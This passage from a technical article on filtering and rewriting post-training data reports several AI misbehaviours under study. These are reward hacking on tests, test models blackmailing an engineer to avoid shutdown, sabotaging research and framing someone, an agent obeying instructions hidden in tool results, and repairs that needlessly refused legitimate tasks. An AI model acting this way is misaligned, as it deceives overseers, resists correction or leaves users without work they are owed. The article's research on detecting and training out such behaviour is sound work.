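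This counterfactual test works only for someone who already knows about the leak, but their method, GRIFT, doesn't require that knowledge. It uses the gradient from the weight formula in the first section, which is the direction training on a trajectory would move the model. Training on two solutions that read alike may still move the model in different directions.

1. GRIFT computes a gradient for each trajectory. To save computation, it does this only for small add-on matrices in five of the model's layers.
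2. It compresses each gradient into a shorter vector, the "fingerprint", and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
3. A strong language model reads the 16 trajectories nearest the center of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.
4. Each trajectory gets a score based on its distance from the two centers, and the developer discards those that look like hacks.

Wang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct partway through RL, before hacking had become dominant, and sampled new solutions from it. They kept the correct ones, filtered them with GRIFT and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The main rival method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer. Of the mathematics solutions that GRIFT kept, 88% passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

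The table gives each model's accuracy when it couldn't rely on the leak.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| RL with the leak, continued | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on random correct solutions | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions kept by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions kept by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| RL on prompts without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |

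On code, ordinary rejection sampling made the model worse than it was at the start, while GRIFT improved it. But GRIFT closed only 37% of the gap to the clean model on mathematics and 22% on code, so fixing the prompts would have been much more effective.

About 12% of the mathematics solutions that GRIFT kept also failed the counterfactual test, ten times the share of cheats in o4-mini's filtered data. The comparison is loose because the tasks and loopholes differ, but starting another round of RL from such a set would be risky while the loophole is still open. Wang and colleagues also found that detection got worse once more than 90% of the trajectories were hacks, because the clustering favors groups of similar size. Detection would probably also suffer if only 1% were hacks, as most developers hope will be the case.

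### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

Even a perfect filter on answers can leave a problem in the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with their tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time.

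The researchers drew ten attempts per problem and selected honest ones. A judge model filtered out remaining hacks, and the researchers found two or three more by hand. This left 146 samples, all with honest code. They then removed the prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on honest samples and left the prompt in place, hacking went down, so the harm came from removing the prompt.

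To see why, write $x$ for the problem, $s$ for the hack-encouraging prompt, $y$ for the model's reasoning and code, and $\pi_0$ for the original model. The samples come from

$$\pi_0(y \mid x, s, \; y \text{ is not a hack}),$$

but SFT raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the same text without $s$. The model is thus learning to behave without the prompt as it used to behave with it, apart from the hacks that the filter removed. The filter looked only at the code, so the prompt's influence on the reasoning stayed in. Half of the retained reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong answer, considered adding a condition to get around this, and then wrote the correct function.

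Under the formula, a model that matched this distribution perfectly would never hack, because the distribution contains no hacks. The increase in hacking may therefore depend on partial learning, in which 146 samples are enough to change the reasoning but not to make every answer honest. One reader of the post expected longer training to reduce the hacking for a similar reason, but nobody reported testing this.

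Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same samples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Hidden statistical traces mostly fail to transfer between different base models, so something readable in the text, most likely the talk about tests, must account for at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where hidden traces may have added to it.

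The experiment was small, with 146 samples and one coding task, plus a multiple-choice version of that task. The most useful missing comparison is training on the code alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. Several readers asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

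This could still plausibly happen by accident, because developers often generate data under elaborate system prompts and then remove the prompts. They can also do this deliberately to instil good traits (see the next section). Something similar can happen during RL, when developers drop the rollouts that contain hacking but related behavior remains in the others (covered in a later section).

### Traits carried by unrelated text

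*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text with no readable connection to the trait. In the paper's best-known experiment, a teacher model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same transfer from teachers with broadly misaligned behavior.

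Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. A simplified version starts with a student whose weights are $\theta_0$ and a teacher whose weights are $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small and includes whatever gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and $\delta$ is

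$$\delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the student has a different base model, because $\delta$ would not have the same meaning for its weights.

The theorem doesn't establish how much of the trait will appear in the student's behavior. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, as in most of the later experiments. For those cases, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

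### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change.

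Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. When they trained models on 10,000 number sequences, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

They also found that transfer depends heavily on the prompt. They fine-tuned one Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the fine-tuned model named the wolf in 98% of its answers about favorite animals. That fell to 13% with no system prompt and 1% with Qwen's usual prompt.

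Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak in transfer at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. Once they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

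With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so it does not reliably prevent transfer. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a few thousand sequences individually, but that with many more, it is simpler to learn the teacher's underlying tendency. Low ranks, and penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values, may have a similar effect because they also favor simple solutions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, using teachers with the trait added directly to their activations.

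Subliminal learning is therefore not only a LoRA artifact, although Nief and colleagues are right that it is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it usually is. But half a million examples is a realistic amount, since several of the SFT sets described earlier are larger. Rejection sampling also often trains a model on the output of a closely related model, which is when this transfer is most likely.

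A student can learn mostly the topic of a teacher's preference and not the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the color crimson, which students named in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

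*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that the student often shifts toward a neighboring trait. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. The data included mathematics solutions and Python code as well as numbers, which makes the result more relevant to post-training. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could easily miss such a shift.

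Most of this work concerns simple preferences. Nature Asia, summarizing the *Nature* paper, lists this as a limitation and says more research is needed on how complex traits might transfer. The line between readable and unreadable traces is also less sharp than the number experiments suggest. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a judge model removes any answer that hints at the trait. The trait still passed between different base models, but Feng and colleagues recount that later investigators found faint clues in the text that people and language models could often recognize.

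### Checking the student and the source

One way to look for an inherited trait is to examine the student's weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe a method called STIFLE that can work without knowing the trait in advance. The developer has one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each. The skills that the copies learn vary with the task, but a trait of the teacher should change all of them in nearly the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, then

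$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

is the most consistent direction of change. The developer can exaggerate the model's movement along $\hat u$ and read what it writes. In their tests, the models began to mention the teacher's favorite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences, and it may not work as well on a habit like cheating, which is closely tied to the task. It also requires several fine-tuning runs per teacher.

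A simpler check is to fine-tune a trial student with the same method and amount of data as the planned training run, then question it. The setup should match because Feng and colleagues found that the same data can transfer a trait in one configuration and not in another. Some questions should be open-ended, because many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. It also makes sense to test with both the system prompt used in training and others, since the prompt mattered a lot in Nief and colleagues' results.

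Checking where the data came from usually takes less work. For each trajectory, a developer can record which model and version generated it, which base model that version came from, and the full prompt, including any system prompt that was later removed. If the generating model shows the trait when tested directly and shares a base with the student, deleting the trajectories that display the trait may not be enough. Regenerating the data with a model that lacks the trait would be safer. Using a teacher with a different base also reduces the risk of hidden transfer, but its text will be less like the student's own, and it doesn't protect against suspect reasoning that is visible in the text, which any model can learn.

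If the generation prompt encouraged the flaw, the developer can keep that prompt during training, as in the run where hacking fell, or regenerate the data under the prompt the student will receive. Without a record of the generation prompt, the 146 samples from GPT-4o-mini would have looked like honest solutions.

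## Rewriting a flawed trajectory

Rewriting keeps a task in the training set even when the recorded attempt is bad. Some procedures edit the original text. Others discard part or all of the attempt and sample again, with guidance that makes a good result more likely. Both need a check before training, because an edit can leave unnoticed flaws in place and a new sample can introduce others.

### Critique and revision

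The best-known editing procedure comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 Anthropic paper. The procedure starts with a helpful model that also complies with harmful requests.

1. The model answers a request designed to elicit something harmful.
2. A prompt shows the model its own answer and a written principle, and asks what is wrong with the answer in light of that principle.
3. Another prompt asks the model to rewrite the answer to remove the problem.
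4. The developers repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles, then fine-tune a model on the original requests and the revised answers, without the critiques.

The fine-tuned model learns to write in one pass what previously took several. But because the same model writes, criticizes and edits, a flaw it can't detect will survive every round.

### Solving again with the answer as a hint

When a solution fails because the reasoning went wrong early, there may be little worth editing. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model solve the problem again with the answer in view. They were teaching GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. Plain rejection sampling stalled, because the model learned nothing from problems it always failed. Their method has four steps:

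1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. For each problem it got wrong, a new prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning.
3. The developers keep all reasoning that ends in the correct answer and delete the hints from the prompts.
4. They fine-tune the original model on this set and repeat the process with the resulting model until it stops improving.

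After this training, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written reasoning. These gains come from rejection sampling and hints together, though Zelikman and colleagues report that the hints made accuracy on arithmetic improve especially quickly.

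A hint also makes a correct answer weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the model can copy the hinted answer and attach almost any explanation to it, as with the leaked answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

In most later rewriting methods, the developer generates samples with extra guidance in the prompt, such as an answer, a principle or a known fix, filters them, and then trains the model on them without the guidance. Training on Azarbal and colleagues' honest samples taught the model to hack because the guidance used to generate them encouraged hacking. If the guidance encourages good conduct, the model can learn to behave as if that guidance were always present.

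### Sampling under a corrective prompt

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) applied this pattern to a model's character. In earlier Anthropic tests built on fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in the alignment training data for the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

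They began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then sampled responses, used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. In another version, they added a corrective system prompt while sampling, applied the same filter, and deleted the prompt before training.

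The most effective prompt told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue openly for changing any rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans.

The table also includes a separate dataset of advice to users, which the next part explains.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
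| Temptation scenarios, sampled normally and filtered | 15% |
| Temptation scenarios, sampled under the corrective prompt and filtered | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, full procedure | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the users' prompts | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, says that "rewriting the responses" brought the rate down to 3%. The longer version shows that the model wrote new responses under the corrective prompt and that nobody edited the old ones. The filter then removed any new response in which the model gave in to the temptation.

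Every response in both filtered datasets behaved correctly, so correct behavior alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The responses written under the corrective prompt contained more reasoning about ethics and values. In one example without the prompt, an assistant that inspects damaged boats weighs its goals at length, then declines to sabotage a rival system. In an example with the prompt, an assistant reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, then plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. It also describes itself as opposed to deception, in almost the same words as the deleted prompt, so the training data present the prompt's instructions as the assistant's own values.

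The datasets may also differ in their scenarios. A corrective prompt probably helps the model resist in harder scenarios, so more of those would pass the filter. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results for some of these comparisons after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so size doesn't explain those results, but the choice of scenarios still could. A cleaner comparison would use only scenarios in which the model resisted both with and without the prompt.

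They also tried selecting responses with the preference model that scored Claude's answers in RL. This worked even worse than the judge's filter, and they believe the preference model was a poor measure of appropriate behavior in these situations. A rewriting procedure that uses such a model to choose the best version would have the same problem.

### Rewriting with the relevant principles in view

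In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around an oversight rule. Kutasov and colleagues built the dataset in six steps using Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

1. They divide the constitution into sections.
2. Claude invents situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
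3. Claude drafts the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it, for example by removing details that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Claude answers under a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it as well as possible.

Training without step 6 reduced the model's misalignment rate only from 22% to 19%, while training with it reduced the rate to about 1%. The dilemmas were the same, so the difference must come from the text of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the first answers and the revisions, so the improvement didn't require a stronger model. But the post doesn't say which changes mattered. The rewritten answers might have given better advice, explained their reasons more fully or been longer.

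The corrective prompt in step 5 did little by itself here, although a corrective prompt had worked well for the temptation scenarios. The prompts and the scenarios both differed, so it isn't clear why. At least in this case, the model's answer still needed a lot of improvement even with a principle in its instructions, and a second pass over the finished answer made those improvements.

With only about 3 million tokens, the advice dataset matched a set of temptation scenarios about 28 times as large, and it generalized better. Training on the temptation scenarios suppressed the behavior in the tests but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training on scenarios so close to the tests. After such training, it almost never blackmailed anyone,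 but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

These experiments are good evidence for improving responses that are already acceptable, but much weaker evidence for repairing bad ones. None of them started with a transcript of the model blackmailing someone and rewrote it as a good example. The filters removed such transcripts, and the advice answers were first drafts that nobody had selected for being wrong. A direct test would be to repair the transcripts that failed the filter and compare them with fresh responses to the same scenarios.

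The post also reports that training another model on a large set of synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude drafted each document, then a new instance listed the draft's conflicts with the constitution and rewrote it before a final scoring step. The post doesn't measure the effect of that rewriting. In a related experiment, models that were better aligned at the start of RL stayed better aligned throughout, although this RL targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

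### Why agent runs are harder to rewrite

A chat answer is a single piece of text, so an editor can change any part of it. An agent run alternates between actions $a_t$ and the results $o_t$ that the tools return:

$$a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T.$$

If a rewriter changes $a_5$, then $o_5$ is the result of a command that no longer appears in the run, and every later action may depend on that result. Suppose an agent deletes a settings file at step 5 and gets an error at step 6 because the file is missing. If the rewriter replaces the deletion with a harmless read, the error stays in the run but no longer has a cause. Fine-tuning on this run would train the model to expect an error that its own actions couldn't have produced.

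After rewriting an action, the developer can most simply end the training example there. This takes little compute, but it discards the rest of the run and doesn't show whether the new action would have worked. Otherwise, the developer has to restore the environment to its state before the rewritten action, run the new action, and let an agent continue from there.

*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a method for rewriting flawed trajectories from agents that operate a computer. The system saves snapshots of the machine at stable points during the run. After a failure, it estimates where the run first went wrong, restores the last good snapshot and resumes with a diagnosis of the mistake as a hint. Only the most efficient successful branch enters the training data.

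*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) does much the same for agents that use graphical interfaces, but reaches the chosen point by replaying the recorded actions. In one example, an agent scrolls through a long list of languages until a reviewing model advises it to search for "Japanese" instead. Replay requires less storage than snapshots, but it works only if the same actions lead to the same state, which is risky to assume for a live website.

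Both methods resume at or before the bad step, so the new ending teaches the model to avoid the mistake. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) resume after it. They let Qwen3.5-9B attempt command-line tasks and saved the machine's state at the end of each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over with the full history. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed, so it had to find the problem itself. Fine-tuning used only the stronger model's text, with the failed attempt masked.

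This addresses a worry about the masked failures discussed earlier, which often end without repair, because every example here ends in a successful recovery. Xie and colleagues also removed recoveries that broke the task's rules or repeated useless commands. After fine-tuning and RL that also started from failed states, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It also recovered from five kinds of error more often than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The 14.6-point gain includes the effect of RL, so it doesn't show how much the rewritten data contributed.

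*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to unsafe reasoning. It stores the beginnings of unsafe reasoning traces and starts new RL attempts from them to train the model to recover and give a safe answer.

Another option is to write a complete corrected run and test it. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026), a model receives its own failed run, such as one in which it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool result, along with feedback on what went wrong. The model then proposes several repairs. For tasks with a working environment, the method resets the environment, runs each repair from the beginning and scores the outcome.

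Many of the repairs were still unsafe, contained invalid tool calls, or avoided the danger by refusing a legitimate task. Because refusing is an easy way to be safe, Yin and colleagues first kept only the repairs that were useful, did not refuse needlessly and used tools correctly. They then dropped any repair if another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

With Qwen3-8B, the full method reduced the success rate of attacks from 81% to 54% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 13% to 39%. Without scoring the repairs, the figures were 62% and 28%, so unscored repairs still helped, but much less. During training, the model's prompt included the failed run, so it practiced correcting a mistake it could see. The results on new tasks suggest that this also made the model less likely to make such mistakes, though RL on the same kind of prompt contributed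 too.

### Using a known fix without leaking it

Programming tasks often come with a known solution, because developers build them from real bugs that someone has already fixed. Showing the agent the fix would make most tasks easy, but the agent might then open the right file without any reason to look there, and a student model trained on that run would learn to guess. Recent methods extract guidance from the fix and then check that the guidance doesn't reveal the fix itself.

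Lv and colleagues did this for the 832 tasks that their teacher model had failed five times. A diagnosing model read the failed runs, the test results and the known fix, then wrote a short "skill" in general terms. A skill might advise an agent to check every place that uses a renamed variable, without naming the variable. A judge model rejected any skill that would let a reader reconstruct the fix, and the diagnosing model then tried again. The teacher attempted each task five more times with that task's skill provided. Before fine-tuning, Lv and colleagues deleted the skill from each run and left the rest unchanged.

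They compared the skills with shorter hints about the specific bug. All three methods in the table used five extra attempts per failed task.

| Treatment of the 832 failed tasks | Tasks recovered | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0 | 59.6% |
| More attempts without guidance | 119 | 63.0% |
| Hints about the specific bug | 352 | 63.8% |
| General skills | 218 | 66.2% |

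The hints recovered far more tasks but produced a weaker student, so the number of tasks recovered isn't a reliable way to judge a rewriting method. When Lv and colleagues gave the teacher guidance written for a different task in the same repository, the skills kept 59% of their effect and the hints only 21%. The skills apparently gave the teacher a way of searching that it could use on other tasks, while the hints gave it locations specific to one task, which may explain the weaker student.

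Without the leakage filter, the student scored 63.6%, about the same as with hints. The filter's judge caught only 78% of the skills that human annotators said gave away the fix. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each new version is another chance for a leak to get through. If a diagnosing model always produced leaky skills and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of a leaky skill passing would be about 22% on the first try and 53% within three tries.

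After the skill is deleted, the teacher's reasoning sometimes refers to guidance that is no longer there. When Lv and colleagues had a model rewrite the reasoning to hide these references, the student's score fell to 62.0%. Withholding the known fix from the diagnosing model reduced the score to 64.2% on its own, and it is unclear whether the rewritten version also did this. Either way, the rewriting seems to have done more harm than the references. The next section discusses why it can be harmful to train on text that a model would not naturally write.

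*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the known fix to guide individual steps, an approach called privileged process supervision. "Privileged" means that the system building the data has access to the fix, which is never shown to the student model.

1. Two model agents turn the fix into a map of what an honest solver would have to establish, and in what order. For example, the solver must find the cause of a bug before planning an edit.
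2. A solver that can't see the fix writes several possible continuations of ten steps each.
3. The system may change one step in a continuation to steer it toward the next item on the map. The solver then redoes everything after that step, so the later tool results are genuine.
4. A check rejects the changed step if it names a file or function that hasn't yet appeared in the tool results. A judge model also rejects it if its reasoning makes claims that those results don't support.
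5. The system picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, adds the first half of it to the run and repeats the process. It keeps the finished run only if the tests pass.

A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting runs solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% for ordinary rejection sampling. When trained on the same number of runs as rejection sampling, it solved 42.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from having more runs, many on tasks that the unaided teacher had failed, and a small part came from better individual runs. Without the check in step 4, the score fell to 43.2% because the student learned to make the same unsupported leaps.

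Successful runs can benefit from rewriting too. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, collected 2,001 successful runs by one model in three harnesses. Many were long and full of commands that made sense only in their own harness. The model summarized each run from the two specialized harnesses as a "runbook" of steps, checks and common pitfalls, then used it to solve the task again in a fresh environment and a standard harness. The training data excluded the runbooks and any run containing a value that the model couldn't have worked out from the task or the environment.

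The original model solved 57.0% of Terminal-Bench 2 within three attempts. Training on the original successes lowered this to 53.4%, and training on the rewritten ones raised it to 74.2%. The rewritten set was more than five times as large, so this doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Li and colleagues read three runs from the model trained on the original successes and found it repeating the same actions without progress. Together with the lower score, this suggests that passing the tests was not enough to make a run worth imitating.

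### Short lessons instead of complete reruns

A developer can also avoid invalid tool results by training on short examples instead of a new run. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that has failed a task reflects on its run and writes up to 24 short examples, each pairing an instruction with a better response. The examples describe what to do differently and contain no long chain of tool results. The system trains a small LoRA adapter on them in about 90 seconds, stores it, and loads it when a similar task comes up.

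This self-directed repair raised a 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate on GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants, from 38.8% to 55.8%. But the system retries after each failure, and three attempts alone raised the original agent's score by 10.9 points. The lessons therefore seem to account for about 6 of the 17 points. The system also needs a way to detect that the first attempt failed, which on GAIA means comparing the answer with the correct one.

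Results on tasks the agent hadn't seen are better evidence of learning. Lessons from easier GAIA tasks raised success on harder ones by 10.5 points. Kansal and colleagues keep each lesson in its own adapter so that new training can't overwrite earlier lessons. Loading an adapter meant for a different kind of task made the agent perform worse than using no adapter, so they added a router that picks a lesson by comparing task descriptions. Combining lessons in one adapter worked less well than keeping them separate, and adding such lessons to a general SFT set may carry a similar risk.

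### A worked example: removing a sneer

Suppose a user asks an agent why a script rejects some dates. The agent reads the script and the error log, then writes, "Did you even read the documentation? The parser needs four-digit years. I'll convert the two-digit ones." It converts them correctly and the tests pass. The run is a good example of debugging, but the agent's opening question is rude to the user.

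If the developer deletes the sneering remark, the message begins with "The parser needs four-digit years." The tool results remain valid because no command has changed. SFT makes this opening more likely in this context and other openings, including the sneer, less likely, because next-token probabilities must sum to one. The model learns to state the problem plainly, but it gets no example of how to be kind to someone who has made a mistake. If the user replied "Sorry, I should have checked", the developer should end the example before that apology, because it no longer responds to anything.

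A model might reword the message to open with "The parser needs four-digit years, which is easy to miss." This teaches a considerate way to point out a mistake and takes almost as little work. But the rewriter can introduce new flaws. If it wrote that the documentation barely mentions the rule, when the agent never opened the documentation, the student would learn to comfort users with invented facts. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes a check for unsupported claims that would also be useful here.

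Both edits can go badly wrong if the run includes the agent's private reasoning. Suppose the reasoning before the message calls the user clueless. If the developer changes only the message, the training example shows a contemptuous thought followed by a polite reply, and the model learns to hide its contempt. Masking the reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because the model still learns to write the polite reply after the contemptuous thought, so the developer has to rewrite the reasoning too.

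A developer can regenerate a trajectory from the turn where it went wrong. If the agent sent a contemptuous message, for example, the developer restores the environment to its state just before the message and samples a new turn under a prompt that asks for respect and patience. The agent then finishes the task. If the new run passes the tests and a check for tone, the developer deletes the added prompt and trains on the run. If the contempt first appeared in the agent's reasoning two turns earlier, the new run should start from that turn instead.

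The new reasoning, message and actions will then be consistent. The model can also learn why to be respectful, for example because the user may be new to the library, and the results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that such reasons help. This version takes the most compute, since the agent has to redo the rest of the task and may fail this time. The corrective prompt can also overcorrect, so the tone check should cover flattery as well as contempt.

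## Keeping rewritten text close to what the model would write

In *FailForge*, the student got worse when a model rewrote the teacher's reasoning to hide references to a deleted skill. One possible reason is distribution shift, a difference between the text a model is trained on and the text it would write itself. Even a correct rewrite can be off-policy if another model wrote it, or if the model being trained wrote it under instructions that the training example leaves out.

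### Why unfamiliar text can do damage

SFT makes the largest updates on target tokens that the model gives low probability. The model assigns every candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, one SFT step raises its score in proportion to $1-p$. The increase is about a hundred times as large for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.99. If a rewrite uses unfamiliar phrasing throughout, much of the update teaches the phrasing rather than the correction.

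These updates change weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so they can weaken its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. In one of its examples, the model must solve a mathematics problem and write the answer only in lowercase letters. A model that has improved at mathematics but got worse at following such instructions fails the task.

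SFT can make a model choose wrong answers even when the training text is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) studies a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2+2. Each option's score has one part for meaning and one for style. SFT on a teacher that prefers certain wordings raises the style part for those wordings. On some prompts, the style part then outweighs the meaning part, and the classifier picks a wrong answer.

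They prove that this can happen to a classifier that starts out perfect on an earlier task and has no preference between wordings. If the teacher's preference between wordings is stronger for one answer than for the other, brief SFT on a second task generally causes errors on both. RL with a reward for correct meaning causes none, because it never starts to favor a wording. The proof covers a linear model, so it shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much forgetting it causes in language models.

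Rewritten text can also carry the rewriter's habits. Some are easy to see, such as opening every answer with reassurance, but others may be hidden, as in subliminal learning.

### The importance ratio

The importance ratio measures how well a text fits the model in training. Write $\mu$ for the rewriter and $y$ for a text of $T$ tokens that it wrote in response to prompt $x$. The ratio is

$$\rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

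A ratio of 1 means both models are equally likely to write the text. In principle, a developer can correct for distribution shift by multiplying each example's weight by its ratio. The rewriter's texts then count, on average, as if the model in training had written them.

Weighting each rewrite by the ratio of the trained model's probability to the rewriter's fails for long texts because small differences multiply. Suppose the rewriter's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token, so the model in training gives each token about 95% of the probability that the rewriter gives it. Over 400 tokens, the gap adds up to 20 nats and the ratio is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, so a typical rewrite would have almost no effect on training. Since the ratios must average 1 over everything the rewriter might produce, a few very rare texts must have enormous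 ratios, and any one of them would dominate the update.

A common remedy is to use a separate ratio for each token and clip it, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. This leaves a ratio of 0.95 unchanged and prevents any single token from dominating. But it corrects the shift only partially, because it doesn't account for how the differences add up across tokens, and the text remains as unfamiliar to the model as before.

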